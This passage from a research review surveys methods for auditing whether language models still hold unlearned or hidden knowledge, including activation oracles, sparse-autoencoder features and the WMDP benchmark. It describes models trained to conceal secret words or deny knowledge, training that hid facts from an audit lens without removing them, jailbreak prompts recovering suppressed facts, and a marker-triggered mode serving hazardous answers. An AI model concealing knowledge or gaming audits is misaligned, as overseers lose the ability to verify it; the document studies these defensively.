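| The same, using words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 (rank correlation, within methods) | 0 |
| Excess revival among models that passed a forgetting test | +0.18 (rank correlation) | 0 |
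| Which individual facts would return (preregistered test) | 0.504 (AUROC) | 0.5 |

Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, and the relationship also held among models made with the same method. This helps a developer choose between versions of an unlearned model. The scores predicted recovery less well among models that already looked as if they had forgotten, which is where an auditor would most need the prediction.

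In the preregistered test, which fixed in advance how the score would be read, J-Access did no better than chance at predicting which individual forgotten facts would later return. A less strict analysis reached an AUROC of only 0.555, where 0.5 is chance. The model's initial probability of giving the correct answer did slightly better, at 0.582. Adding J-Access to the simpler measures improved the AUROC by 0.0002.

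Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route by which a model retrieves facts but leaves the facts themselves in place, so retraining on a few authors reopens the route for all of them. If so, J-Access would measure how firmly the route is blocked, and the details of the retraining would determine which facts the model recovers first. This fits the design of the TOFU benchmark, in which all the facts concern one kind of entity and share a question-and-answer format. It also resembles Gottesman and Geva's finding that a retrained model still encoded facts that its later layers kept out of its answers.

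Song and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and a simpler one could account for much of the result. A reading for one fact may be very noisy. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings makes the typical error ten times smaller, so the average could predict a model's behaviour well even if each reading were nearly useless. If noise is the problem, more prompts per fact might improve the fact-level forecast, but they would not help if the information was absent before retraining.

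Some facts may also be harder to remove than others, whatever the method. Boglioni and colleagues suggest this because, when they retrained their unlearned 7-billion-parameter models, two quite different methods brought back the email addresses of largely the same invented people. They treat the observation as tentative, since few addresses came back with either method. If it holds up, some property of a fact that J-Access doesn't capture should help to predict its return.

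UDS also varies between facts, and the variation seems meaningful. In one model that had learned to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions had an average UDS of 0.62, while names, book titles and other kinds of answer all averaged below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes", which changes deeper layers, but has no particular relation to a book title. A whole-model average would hide this difference. But they did not test whether the facts with low scores were the ones that came back, so a fact's score can't yet be used to predict whether it will return.

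Goel and colleagues also turn their pair of probes into a reading for individual questions, which requires only the original and unlearned models. If the two probes put the probability that a question belongs to the forget set at $p_1$ and $p_2$, the risk score is

$$\text{risk} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\,(1 - |p_1 - p_2|).$$

The risk score is high only when both probes are confident and agree. For a question about one invented author's writing style, the probes' estimates were 0.92 and 0.85, giving a risk of 0.82. For a question about another author's popular book, they were 0.95 and 0.17, giving a risk of 0.12. When Goel and colleagues made an RMU model decline high-risk questions, its forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.83 and its general usefulness fell slightly.

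That makes the score a reasonable trigger for extra caution. But like their residual score, it measures membership in the forget set, not knowledge. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot provide certified guarantees.

### What invented authors can't settle

The main evidence for both UDS and J-Access comes from TOFU, which uses facts about fictional authors that models learn only in a short extra training run. Maini and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B's answers scored 0.36 for overlap with the correct wording before that run and 0.98 after it. Given Deeb and Roger's warning about such facts, the threshold of 0.77 and the median of 0.69 may not apply to a pathogen that appears in thousands of a model's training documents.

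Those overlap figures also show how high a model can score without knowing anything about the authors. Half of 0.98 is 0.49, which isn't far above the 0.36 scored by a model never trained on them. Under Song and colleagues' rule, a fact could therefore count as revived partly because the model had relearned how TOFU answers are phrased. Subtracting the reference model's revival rate corrects for this on average, but it can't show which of the revived facts were real memories. This may explain some of the noise in the fact-level test.

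The benchmark's multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B answered well over 63% of them correctly without any training on the authors, often because the wording of the options gave the answer away. Its researchers removed the guessable questions. UDS and J-Access do not rely on these questions, but an auditor who wanted to check either score against the model's answers to them would also need to remove the guessable ones.

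TOFU could also make individual facts look less predictable than real ones. A model sees each TOFU question-and-answer pair about equally often, whereas some real facts appear many times in pretraining data and others only once. That variation might give a fact-level audit more to detect. This is a guess, because nobody has run the J-Access forecast on facts from pretraining. For facts as obscure as most hazardous details, the readings might just as easily be worse.

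### Training a model to pass the audit

If less access goes with slower recovery, training a model to lower its J-Access score might make unlearning more durable. Song and colleagues tested this by adding an access penalty to the unlearning objective. They trained three models at each of two penalty strengths and three with no penalty. The table compares these models with ones that ordinary unlearning had changed either slightly or deeply, as measured by UDS.

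| Model | J-Access | UDS | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |

In the gradient difference and RMU models, which had no such penalty, low J-Access came with little recovery. But under the penalty, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55 while recovery rose from 0.283 to 0.387, and UDS hardly moved. Song and colleagues conclude that the penalty hid the knowledge from the lens without deleting it. The penalty also made the models somewhat less useful in general, so part of the extra recovery might come from interference with the main unlearning objective. In either case, the lower J-Access score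 wrongly suggested that the knowledge was harder to recover.

The unchanged UDS is only partly reassuring, because although hiding the facts did not raise the score, the score also did not fall when the facts became easier to recover. With the moderate penalty, UDS was 0.78, just above the threshold that Lee, Kim and Jo suggest for calling a model erased, yet about 35% of the facts came back. Nobody has reported what happens when a developer trains a model to raise its UDS, and there is little reason to assume that UDS would stay more reliable under such training than J-Access did.

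Training against an internal measure can backfire, but PARS, the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues built from their probes, made relearning slightly harder on news articles. Either way, a measure used in training is no longer independent evidence, so an auditor might keep some tests secret from the developer or retrain the model on separate facts.

### Unlearning through recognition features

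The same problem arises for SAE features. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model treat a famous person as someone it doesn't know. They used the recognition features found by Ferrando and colleagues, which respond differently to known and unknown names.

Their starting point is a clever substitute for the missing reference model. A model that had never read about Harry Potter should react to his name roughly as the existing model reacts to a made-up name, such as "Jaime Vasquez". The researchers therefore chose features whose activity differed by more than 40 percentage points between known and unknown names. They then trained the model to minimise

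$$\mathcal{L}_l = \sum_{j \in \text{known}} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{unknown}} \max(c - z_j,\, 0),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ before the SAE sets negative values to zero, measured on the last token of the person's name. The first sum pushes the known-entity features below $-c$ and the second pushes the unknown-entity features above $c$. Once a feature has passed its target, it adds nothing more to the loss, so the training has a natural stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks.

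The test covered 100 real people and stopped before accuracy on other subjects fell by more than 10%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the chosen people fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, compared with 56.9% for the best alternative method. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 80.1% to 57.1%, compared with 71.6%. Accuracy on related facts that the models were supposed to keep barely changed.

This is good selectivity, but a model that answers about half of the questions correctly still has information about the person. The Llama model also did much better on jailbreak prompts (56.3%) than on plain questions (37.9%), a gap that hardly existed before unlearning, so some of the facts it no longer gave when asked directly must still have been available.

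To see whether the knowledge had left the activations, Yamashita and colleagues checked the recognition features for 20 people. The known-entity features had become less active and the unknown-entity features more active, as expected, since the model was trained to produce exactly that change. In a more informative check, they converted the activation on each person's name into words, as Geva and colleagues did, and measured the share of words related to the person. That share fell substantially in the middle and later layers, whereas gradient ascent left it almost unchanged.

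However, they made these internal measurements on models trained until accuracy on the person reached zero, or for the full 200 rounds if it never did. Models trained more moderately, which kept their other knowledge, might have retained more about the person. The researchers also did not retrain the models to see whether the facts returned. They tested only people, so it isn't known how the method would work on organisms or substances.

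If a known-entity feature remains active on the name after such training, the training has failed at its own aim and the auditor has reason to keep looking. An inactive feature is almost no evidence that the facts are gone, because the training would have silenced it whether or not they survived. When Ferrando and colleagues' model declined to discuss a famous basketball player, the features signaled "unknown" even though every fact about the player was still in the weights.

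Shi and colleagues saw something similar in image generators. The features they selected distinguished prompts with a concept from prompts without it at an average AUROC of 0.75 before erasure and 0.55, close to chance, afterward. This drop isn't surprising, because they chose features partly for being less active after erasure. In many of these generators, however, the concept could still be brought back.

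An auditor could learn more from prompts that avoid the training target. Yamashita and colleagues changed the activation on the last token of a person's name, so a prompt that describes the person without naming them, like those in J-Access, would not contain that token. Made-up names could also serve as a baseline for such a test, since they take almost no effort to create and require no second model. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline would be imperfect, because a model that had never trained on texts about a person might still react differently to that person's name than to an invented one.

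## Can a model trained to read activations name what another model is hiding?

Probes, SAEs and the Jacobian lens can only return answers from a fixed set. A probe detects the property its designer chose, an SAE detects the features in its dictionary, and the lens ranks single tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods cannot express a concept outside their set. This seriously limits auditors, because SAE dictionaries tend to lack features for rare entities. An alternative is to train a second language model to take activations as input and describe them in words. This model doesn't need a feature for each entity, and an auditor can ask it a question without first listing the possible answers.

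### Models with a planted secret

Testing a reader requires a model that holds back something the researchers already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

- "Taboo" models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data, so they have to infer it from the hints.
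- "User gender" models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer as if they know whether the user is male or female, but deny knowing it.
- A "side constraint" model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction is.

A smaller language model played the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, together with the output of one internal method, and had to guess the secret. One method was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into words as Geva and colleagues did. Another used SAE features. Since many features are active at once, the researchers ranked them by

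$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature that is rarely active therefore ranks above an equally strong one that is active on everything.

On ordinary conversations, both methods made the auditor's guesses more accurate in most settings. The methods gave almost no help on the original models, which had no secret, so the improvement came from the secret rather than the conversation. Lists of words helped more than written descriptions of SAE features, which were often too broad to identify a particular secret.

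The internal methods did worse on direct demands for the secret. They still helped somewhat with gender and the side constraint, but hardly at all with Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a demand without using the secret word internally, leaving little to find in the activations. For comparison, the best prompting methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and the side constraint.

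In an earlier draft of the study, internal methods did much better on Taboo. The researchers had trained each Taboo model only on material about its secret, which biased its activations towards that secret. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose activation reader, which they call an activation oracle. It starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read, and learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In about 600,000, it predicts the words just before or after the tokens the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The remaining 64,000 are questions about the instructions a chatbot has received, such as what tone it should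 take.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. If $v$ is an activation from the model under audit and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the open-model oracles replace $h$ after their second layer with

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

This adds the direction of $v$, rescaled to the length of $h$. The oracle then answers the question. Its training data includes activations only from the original model, never from a version with a planted secret.

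On the Taboo task, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, which used the logit lens. Both figures are for Gemma 2 9B and for direct requests for the word. The earlier methods barely worked on this variant, so the figures don't show that the oracle is five times better in general. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

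Even on direct demands, the methods weren't tested under quite the same conditions. The earlier methods passed their clues to a 4-billion-parameter auditor, while the oracle was itself a 9-billion-parameter model. Cywiński and colleagues averaged over three secret words, while Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20. On Taboo, the oracle did noticeably better with activations from a single token at the start of the model's reply than with those from the whole prompt, but the whole prompt worked better on the other tasks. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would have trouble choosing between them.

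### Facts about named people

A secret word is very different from a fact about an entity. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to auditing what a model knows about entities by teaching models about 100 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They shuffled these attributes so that nobody could guess them from the names, and trained the models on 500 short texts per person. Then they gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only the person's name and asked, for instance, what the person's favourite food was.

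The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for copies not trained as oracles. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly, so their oracles missed at least four-fifths of the facts the models could state. An auditor who was 50% sure that a model held such a fact should still be about 45% sure after the oracle fails to name it.

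The oracle may have failed partly because the activations it received didn't contain the facts. When the researchers turned the questions into yes-or-no form, the open models' own accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. This suggests that the models had learned to produce the facts in one format without encoding them robustly whenever the name appeared. On a similar dataset, linear probes reached only 25%. Much of this knowledge may therefore have been stored and expressed without being readable from the name alone.

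### When to believe an answer

An oracle usually gives an answer whether or not it has good grounds for one. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell which answers are correct. They tested four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on models hiding one of 20 words, and collected 6,000 samples per method from each oracle. The table shows the range across the four oracles. AUROC measures how well each confidence score separates correct from incorrect answers.

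| Source of the confidence | Answers correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| The oracle's probabilities for a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was right. One oracle gave "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among samples was much more informative, and scoring a list of candidates was better still.

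An oracle can have information about a secret and still fail to write it. Most wrong answers gave a generic word, such as "secret" or "password", or no word at all, instead of one of the 20 candidates. When the researchers made the oracles score the candidates on those same samples, the correct word came first in a third to a half of cases.

An auditor looking for a known hazard can list candidate answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did with "Volvo Buses", but one who doesn't know what the model might be hiding has to rely on agreement among samples. Every model in this test had a secret word, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be about a model with nothing to hide. Auditors would need to know this to judge the risk of false alarms.

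In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that an oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 19.4% of cases remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. Because this filter discards about four in five cases, it is reasonable for confirming that a model knows something but very poor for ruling it out. The improved training they propose made answers more specific and less often false, but they report that oracles still hallucinate frequently.

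### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse after training on activations from the model under audit. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). On models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

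The problem was specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe could still read the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. Removing the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most.

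A plausible reason is that a word present in the background of every training example doesn't help the oracle answer any of the training questions, so the oracle learns to ignore that word. If so, it should be less likely to ignore facts from pretraining, because a fact about one organism is irrelevant to most texts. But a blind spot would be hard to notice, because an auditor might test the oracle on models with other secrets, find that it reads them fairly well, and trust it on the one secret it has learned not to report.

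The size of the effect is uncertain. All the oracles did worse on models that refused to discuss their word, and the gaps between oracles were smaller for those models. The 94% also comes from models trained without any unrelated chat, the condition that had made internal methods look too good in Cywiński and colleagues' earlier draft.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which, unlike an activation oracle, doesn't need questions with known answers for training. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, much as an SAE learns to rebuild activations from features.

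Anthropic tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Auditors using the method's descriptions identified the motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data that caused it, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes invent details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and independent confirmation instead of relying on single claims. The method is therefore hard to use for checking one precise fact.

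*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Reconstructing an activation well from its description therefore doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

The training objective may also favour common content over what an auditor needs. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that some kinds of useful information appeared less often in the descriptions as training went on, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest this happens because such information contributes too little to reconstructing the activation. If so, a description could omit an obscure fact for much the same reason that an SAE has no feature for it.

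### Reading the activations or guessing?

A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle read the fact from the activations. Much of its training is predicting nearby text, so it may reconstruct the words around an activation and infer the answer from them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. They gave Qwen3 32B problems with and without a necessary number, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its responses to both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases, and never identified what was missing. Qwen may not have represented the missing number at those words, but the result is what one would expect if the oracle relied on the text.

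Planted secrets largely avoid this problem. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, the secret word never appeared in the text the activations came from, and without activations the oracle could have been right at most one time in 20. These experiments are good evidence that an oracle can name something a model learned in training but does not write.

Experiments on Taboo models are weaker evidence about knowledge from pretraining. A Taboo model's secret word matters in almost every conversation about the game, and training on it can leave traces elsewhere too. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and had natural language autoencoders describe the difference. The descriptions revealed most of the secret words, and the most informative tokens came before the user's message began. A fact about an obscure organism would probably leave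 no such trace until a text brought it up. An auditor also usually wouldn't have a reference model that lacks the fact to use for the subtraction. Cywiński and colleagues themselves caution that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a test without planting any information in the model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than with the text. This is encouraging, because the activations contained information that the model could not report. But that information came from the text it was given, so the test provides little evidence about stored facts. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better from the text alone than Qwen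 did with the descriptions.

Testing on censored models is closer to a real audit than testing on models with planted secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes this alternative because some Chinese models know facts about politically sensitive events that they deny or refuse to discuss. When Jakkli and colleagues tried an oracle on three such topics, it always distinguished them from harmless ones. However, an ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the text of the conversation did about as well on most prompts. The oracle also revealed some of the censored information more readily when it received no activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already knew the facts, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship.

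An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has stored a fact can still get useful evidence from a lightly retrained copy of it. If the copy can state an obscure fact that its new training data didn't contain, the original weights probably held that fact. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greater after unlearning. An oracle built from the model as it was before unlearning could identify a name from the activations and supply the removed fact from its own weights, leading the auditor to conclude that unlearning had failed even if it had worked. The auditor could check for this by giving the same oracle the name as plain text, because any fact it then states cannot have come from the unlearned model.

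## What has been shown for hazardous knowledge itself?

Researchers have mostly tested features and probes on harmless subjects, such as basketball players, London boroughs and invented authors. There is much less work on hazardous knowledge, and most of it relies on the WMDP benchmark, which is still in regular use. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used it to compare a new unlearning method with RMU.

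### What WMDP measures

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for *The WMDP Benchmark*, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first worked out how a language model might help someone carry out a biological, chemical or computer attack, then wrote four-option questions about what that person would need to know. Because publishing a test of the most dangerous facts would be dangerous, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them. Experts also removed any question they considered too sensitive.

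To check this proxy, the benchmark's creators tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public score tracks knowledge of more dangerous material on average, but it doesn't show whether a model knows any particular fact.

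The creators argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge. The first claim is doubtful for models after unlearning, because Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining.

WMDP also scores broad topics, not specific entities. Similarly, a high mark on an exam about birds would suggest that a student knew a lot about birds, but the exam might include only four questions about emperor penguins. With four options per question, a student who guessed would get at least two of those four right 26% of the time.

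Many of the questions are easy to guess. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of the biology questions. When they removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 remained.

### Suppressing biology features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether suppressing SAE features could remove the knowledge that WMDP measures. They used the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2B answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, slightly fewer than it would have by always choosing the longest option. To find questions whose answers the model knew, they put the options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 questions it got right every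 time. This excludes questions it got right only because it favoured a certain position, such as option A. But the longest option is the longest in any order, so the model may have got some of the 172 right by choosing the longest option.

Their main example is a feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2B's 18 layers. It was active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest value was 10.9 on WMDP's biology text and 2.6 on the same amount of ordinary web text. The researchers chose a question on which the feature was active mainly on the correct option, and replaced the feature's value wherever it was active:

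$$f_i(x) \;\to\; -c \quad \text{whenever } f_i(x) > 0.$$

With $c = 0$, which switches the feature off, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. A value of −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift to one of the wrong options, and by about −20 the model gave that option more than 99%.

The model therefore didn't need the feature to answer correctly. Changing the answer required pushing the feature in the opposite direction by almost twice its highest natural value. The model then put almost all its probability on a wrong answer, whereas if it had lost the fact, it would probably have spread its probability over several options.

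Farrell and colleagues then suppressed several features at once. They measured how often each feature was active on WMDP's biology papers and on Wikipedia text, discarded those active too often on Wikipedia, and selected the ones most often active on the papers. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing 10 to 20 features could lower accuracy on the biology questions about as much as RMU did. It did more damage than RMU to answers about unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete with RMU.

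To test whether the direction of the push mattered, they also pushed along the direction of a randomly chosen feature whenever a biology feature was active. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2B it lowered accuracy just as effectively. The biology features in Gemma 2B may therefore have served mainly to detect biology text, after which almost any large disturbance was enough to spoil the answers.

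The low scores after RMU may also partly reflect disruption. Gemma 2B chose option A for 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. Farrell and colleagues' method doesn't change the model's weights, and they acknowledge that the model still contains the knowledge.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, were more optimistic. They worked with the base version of Gemma 2 2B and selected features that were active on hazardous biology text but rarely on safe biology text. Since many features are slightly active much of the time, they intervened only when a selected feature's activation passed a small threshold. One method, Clamp Prime, then sets the selected features to a large negative value. The other, Refusal Clamp, leaves them unchanged and instead changes a single feature labeled as related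 to refusals.

To combine forgetting and side effects in one number, they first calculated how much of a model's accuracy above guessing survived:

$$R = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25}\right).$$

Their overall score, which they call alignment, is $R_{\text{general}} \times (1 - R_{\text{hazardous}})$. A perfect method would score 1. The table shows the best result for each method.

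| Method | WMDP biology questions | General knowledge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest overall score, but its lead over RMU is tiny and it does the most damage to general knowledge. These results show that feature suppression can come close to RMU on this test, but they do not show that it removes facts. Refusal Clamp uses the biology features only to detect the subject. It pushes the refusal feature down, which should make refusals less likely if the label is right, yet accuracy falls almost to chance. This seems more likely to result from a general disruption in how the model processes such text than from lost knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the weights could easily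 remove the intervention.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made Farrell and colleagues' experiment one of eight standard tests for SAEs in *SAEBench*. They suppress different numbers of features at different strengths, and discard any setting that lowers accuracy on unrelated subjects below 99% of its original level. The SAE's score depends on the lowest accuracy on WMDP's biology questions among the remaining settings. The test again uses only questions that the model answers correctly in every order of the answer choices.

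Published SAEs scored close to zero in the latest layers tested in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, even with a million features. The models had the knowledge, because they answered the questions, but suppressing features in those layers could not disrupt their answers without too much other damage. An auditor who took this failure as evidence that the models lacked the knowledge would have been wrong.

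SAEBench includes a test about particular entities, but these are cities and Nobel laureates. It checks whether editing a few features can change one fact without changing others, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. Its unlearning test covers only the broad subject of hazardous biology. Karvonen and colleagues had little choice of subject, since Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one existing unlearning test set.

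### Why a topic feature is not evidence about an entity

The evolution feature in Gemma 2B could be active on text about finches, moths or bacteria. It responds to the subject of the text, which the model can identify from the words without knowing much about the species. If a bird migration feature is active on 99% of questions about the Arctic tern's route, whether or not a model knows the route, then seeing it active should not change an auditor's confidence that the model knows the route.

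The same caution applies to features with alarming labels. Templeton and colleagues reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3 Sonnet had features related to dangerous and criminal content, including biological weapons. They warned against inferring much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, for example, is different from being able to lie or actually lying.

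Topic features can still be useful for a different task, detecting dangerous requests. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe preliminary experiments at Anthropic with classifiers trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. Some classifiers used SAE features and others used the full activations. For one experiment, they trained a million-feature SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, with extra biology text in the SAE's training data.

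Feature classifiers did slightly better than classifiers using full activations on most prompts written by language models, but slightly worse on a set written by people. Their advantage was clearer on prompts translated into other languages or put into unusual encodings, where they had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for full activations. Bricken and colleagues still describe full activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

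They also trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on features. They did not investigate why, but suggest that the SAE may underestimate its features and leave traces of them in this remainder. An auditor who looked only at the features would ignore a part of the activations that carries much of the same information.

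Using features lets researchers inspect what a classifier has learned. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for academic formatting counted strongly towards "harmless" because it happened to be common in the harmless training examples. When they added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the results harmless. An auditor's probe for hazardous knowledge could similarly learn an accidental pattern in its training data.

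Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that the model can recognise a dangerous request. A model needs that ability in order to refuse, but could have it without knowing any of the facts the user wants.

### Looking behind refusals

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to an internal audit by asking whether two models that refuse dangerous requests equally often can still differ internally. For each of three sizes of Qwen1.5, they trained one copy on 1,000 safe responses and another on 1,000 harmful responses and then the same safe ones. Afterwards, both copies almost never complied with harmful requests.

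The researchers gave the models 800 prompts covering eight kinds of harm, such as privacy abuse and economic wrongdoing. As each model answered, they used the Jacobian lens, the tool behind J-Access, to list the 20 highest-ranked words in the model's intermediate layers. An automated judge, blinded to which model the words came from, marked those that expressed a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one case, "credentials" ranked highly while the model refused a request about unauthorised access.

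At all three sizes, the models with earlier harmful training averaged more of these words per list. The largest difference was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine lists. When Yang and colleagues later trained both copies on harmful examples, the previously exposed copies also became compliant faster at first. The internal difference was small, but it appeared before this further training, when counting refusals showed no difference between the models.

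It is much weaker evidence about knowledge. The harmful training may have taught the model new facts, or it may only have made the model produce harmful words more readily. A model could also produce "credentials" without knowing how to gain unauthorised access, because the word is so obviously associated with it. Human reviewers confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant to their prompts, but they did not check how the judge sorted words into harmful means and safety warnings, and the main result depends on that sorting.

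A model's refusals can also change a lot while its knowledge barely changes. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) reduced a Qwen model's compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, but its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. He acknowledges that his method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. He also reports that the model showed no recovery over 100 steps of retraining, but it had very little to recover, because it had lost only about 24 of some 980 correct answers.

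Some developers may prefer to keep hazardous knowledge in a model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker comes before its reply and to refuse otherwise. The marker is meant to be available only to the software that runs the model, not to users. An outside auditor using the ordinary interface would therefore see refusals even though the developer had deliberately kept the knowledge.

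### Models trained without the hazardous texts

Training a model without the relevant texts is a better way to learn what missing knowledge looks like. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

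The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model had extracted from WMDP's collection of biology papers. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second classifier in the final stage to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. The classifier step used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

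O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, barely above the 46% scored by always choosing the longest option. They therefore relied on stricter tests. One used only the 868 questions that were harder to guess. Another scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. The filtered models performed at about chance on this second test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

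They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training, such as circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

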